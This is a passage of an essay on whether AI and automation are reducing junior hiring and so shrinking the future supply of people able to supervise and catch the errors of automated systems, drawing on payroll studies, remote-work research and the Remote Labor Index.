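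The most relevant result for oversight comes from Germany. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, and that new service jobs made up for the loss. Factories mostly kept their existing workers but hired fewer young people into the trade.

### Frey and Osborne's forecast

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether machines could do the work of each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on these judgements and on ratings of the skills each occupation requires, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate how likely each of 702 occupations was to be automated.

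The figure was badly wrong as a forecast of unemployment. The number of American employees rose from about 136 million in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025. Loan officers had a 98% risk score, yet the country had roughly 300,000 of them a decade later. Frey and Osborne could fairly answer that they had estimated what machines might be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues repeated the exercise using the tasks that individual workers reported, and put the share at high risk at only 9%. Many people in "automatable" occupations spent part of their day on tasks that machines did badly.

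The ranking of occupations also looks inaccurate now. Frey and Osborne gave writers and software developers about a 4% risk of automation, but both jobs are now highly exposed to language models. Current studies of AI and employment also score occupations by exposure, so they could be wrong in similar ways.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to language models.

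Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three groups, employment of people the same age rose by about 10%. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

This figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since people already in exposed jobs left or lost them no more often than others did. The gap was widest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not follow the same pattern of decline in occupations where AI mostly helps people with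 their own work.

The researchers call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. They report several reasons for caution:

- **Education:** exposed jobs employ far more graduates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 percentage points, but it halves after adjustment for education. With further adjustments for remote work and interest rates, it is about 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, however, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in formal education.
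- **Earlier trends:** exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and began to fall back before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they then kept falling for more than three years.
- **The sample:** in a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health and public administration.

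There is therefore fairly strong evidence that young people's employment fell behind in some office jobs exposed to AI, but much weaker evidence that AI was the main reason. A study of firms that adopted AI gives some support to the AI explanation. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell by about 9%, relative to other firms, at firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, within six quarters of early 2023. The trend in senior employment did not change. But firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

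### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that language models can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to remote work and their exposure to AI. It covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analysed separately, each kind of exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires in highly exposed occupations, relative to much less exposed ones. When Lambert and Schindler included both, remote work still predicted the fall, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

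They offer a plausible mechanism. Beginners need supervision, which is harder at a distance, and learn partly by sitting near people who know more. In one study they cite, software engineers who worked close to their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their code. A firm that can no longer train beginners cheaply has a reason to hire people who already know the job.

The timing also favours this explanation. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), the Harvard economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. A New York Fed analysis cited in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.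 Frank and colleagues (2026) also date the decline in AI-exposed jobs to before generative AI, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires. The payroll study defined "junior" by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and defined it partly by role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work is unlikely to explain that.

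Remote work and AI may both be reducing junior hiring. Deming suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI. Whatever the cause, the decline can shrink the supply of future supervisors, because people who never get a first job don't learn the trade. But the remedy depends heavily on the cause. If remote work is to blame, more days in the office and better mentoring might bring junior hiring back.

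### Graduates, firms and other countries

Figures for graduates are mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed data showing that 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026 and that 42% were in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Yet employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more graduates than the year before, after planning a small cut the previous autumn. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent graduates, according to Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*

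The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young workers. This is good evidence that something broader is affecting them. It doesn't rule out a further effect of AI, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between exposed and unexposed jobs that don't require a degree.

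Few firms used AI when graduates' job prospects began to worsen. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023. Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026 show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so part of the difference from 2023 comes from the wording. AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring in 2026 than in 2023, but these figures don't measure how much work firms have handed over to it.

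Researchers linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Rost and Stephany also describe a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that the recession was the main cause of young workers' difficulties. Swedish data look more like the American payroll data.

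### How much paid remote work AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index tests what AI agents can do, whereas employment figures record what firms have already done. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

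*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test of how many freelance projects AI agents can complete. The full set has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about twice the rate of the next best model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

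The score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, so the low starting point offers little reassurance. But even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real clients change their minds, leave things out and need someone to work out what they want.

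The result also shows why experienced people are still needed, since an agent that succeeds on one project in six is useful only to someone who can tell which one succeeded. To identify the successes, the Center for AI Safety needed professionals to produce the reference work and people to judge the agents' attempts against it.

### Whether people who understand the work are leaving

Experienced workers are not yet disappearing from exposed jobs. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% between late 2022 and mid-2026. Judging by headcount alone, most organisations should still have people who learned the work before language models could do it.

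Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 and found that managers expected to hire fewer experienced people over the next two years, and even fewer beginners. The researchers had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff, who could check its output. Firms may revise these expectations if unchecked errors prove expensive.

Job titles are a weak measure of what workers know. A programmer who approves AI-written code all day still counts as a programmer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew, but people reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

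Knowledge of how an automated system works can also disappear long after the system has replaced workers. In April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment system, Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Software had been processing the claims for decades, and most people who understood it had retired. Employment figures would not have revealed this problem because they don't count how many people can still repair a particular system.

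### The supply of future supervisors

Gan distinguishes *execution*, such as drafting a report or writing code, from *evaluation*, which is judging whether the result is right. Like Bainbridge, he argues that people learn to judge work by doing it, so AI that takes over execution also removes the practice future reviewers need.

The number of senior reviewers in his model changes from year to year according to

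S(t+1) = (1 − δ) S(t) + μ N(t − L),

where δ is the share of seniors who leave each year, N is the number of beginners, L is the number of years a beginner takes to become senior, and μ is the share who get that far. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers, 3.3% of them leave each year, and training takes ten years. Then firms permanently cut their intake of beginners by a fifth. For ten years the number of seniors stays at 1,000. After that it drifts down towards 800, and reaches the halfway point of 900 about 31 years after the cut.

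This long delay makes the problem easy to miss and slow to repair. The delay also means data from the 2020s can't yet show whether the prediction is right, and Gan says it remains untested. In the closest test available, he compared the employment of younger and older workers up to 2025 and found no effect, though he could not observe hiring.

Gan found that employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations with a larger share of execution, but this was already true in 2012–2016, and the pattern did not clearly change after 2022. An occupation whose share of execution was 10 percentage points higher grew by about 1.4 percentage points a year less in 2022–2025, the same as in 2016–2019. Occupations with more of the work in which people learn to judge were therefore growing more slowly than other white-collar occupations well before generative AI, and Gan's data do not show why.

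Rost and Stephany's experiment suggests that firms will next hand over standardised tasks, on which beginners usually start. The researchers asked managers to imagine that they needed more staff, and randomly described the work as either standardised or dependent on professional judgement. When the work needed judgement, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human oversight as slightly more important, by 0.15 points.

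The best direct evidence that technology can cut off training comes from surgery. Matthew Beane spent two years observing how trainee surgeons learned at American teaching hospitals, and published the results in 2019. In traditional operations, a surgeon needs extra hands, so the trainee does part of the work and gradually takes on more. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control all the instruments from a console, so trainees spent much of the operation watching. Only a minority became competent, often by practising in ways that broke the hospital's norms. The robot disrupted the apprenticeship by making the trainee's help unnecessary, even though it made no decisions and did not replace the surgeon. The study was mainly observational and did not follow the trainees through their careers to see whether their patients did worse.

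AI can also teach. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a large study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant helped novices much more than experienced workers, apparently by passing on what the best staff did. The original study found that workers with two months' experience who used the assistant performed about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Workers who had used the assistant also did better than before when it was temporarily unavailable, which suggests they had learned something. The programmers in Anthropic's trial learned less with AI, so the effect probably depends on whether the tool shows people how to do the work or does it for them. Neither study tested whether novices became good at catching the AI's errors.

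The number of reviewers can keep up while their quality declines. Gan studied ICLR, a leading machine learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. Papers have continued to receive about four reviews each since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Rapid growth in submissions could explain these changes even if training has not failed.

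Nobody seems to have followed beginners who trained with AI until they became supervisors and then measured how many faults they caught. Such a study would take many years, but professional bodies could start now to count trainee posts as well as total jobs, and to test each new cohort on the same set of planted errors.

Firms may not keep training beginners on their own, since a rival can hire a beginner once someone else has paid to train her. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Amanda Pallais showing that firms similarly hire too few inexperienced people, because hiring a beginner reveals how good she is and other employers benefit from that information. Governments already pay American teaching hospitals to train doctors, partly because hospitals would otherwise train too few. They could support trainee posts in other fields where mistakes are serious, although nobody has shown that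 this would produce people able to supervise AI.

### Workers' power to refuse

Workers can sometimes make their employer drop a project that managers want. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the targeting software used in Iran, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees had influence because the company could not easily replace them. But Palantir took over much of the work, so their refusal mostly changed which company did it.

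Unions can get more lasting limits when they bargain for a whole industry. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. The studios had little finished work to fall back on. The strike would have cost them much less if they could already have produced acceptable scripts without writers.

No study seems to have measured whether AI has weakened workers' bargaining power, so the evidence is indirect. If employers had much less need for workers in jobs exposed to AI, we might expect those workers' pay to fall behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base pay, which counts mildly against a large loss of bargaining power, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. However, hiring has slowed across all age groups since 2022. Workers who expect to spend months finding another job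 are less likely to risk the one they have, though a weak economy has that effect with or without AI.

The number of jobs is also a poor measure of workers' power to stop operations. A few engineers who run an automated port could stop it more easily than hundreds of dockers could have, provided nobody else knows how to run it. But if the port's owner can replace those engineers with AI agents, the company's other workers may be unable to stop anything, even if they all keep their jobs.

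### When jobs and control come apart

The economist James Bessen examined 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found only one that had since disappeared mainly because of automation, the lift operator. People kept control of lifts, which remained easy to understand and safe to stop. Passengers choose the floor, brakes stop a falling car automatically, and inspectors understand the machinery and test it regularly.

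The officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets in seconds still had their jobs, and so did the Patriot crews of 2003, but neither group had the time or evidence to catch an error. A country could lose a good deal of control in this way without any change in its unemployment rate.

Job displacement therefore matters to oversight mainly when it removes people who can recognise faults or prevents others from learning to do so. The decline in junior hiring, whatever its cause, is the clearest warning in the current data, because a shortage of experienced reviewers would take decades to appear and about as long to correct.
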